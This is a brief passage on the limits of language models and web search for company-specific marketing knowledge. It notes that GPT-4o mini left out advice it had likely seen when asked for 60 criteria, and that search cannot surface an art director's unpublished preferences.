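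GPT-4o mini was probably trained on similar advice, but did not include it when asked for 60 criteria. A search can find such advice if someone has published it. For the company with several hundred slogans, a search would find the marketing advice that experts also read, but nothing about what the company's art director likes.
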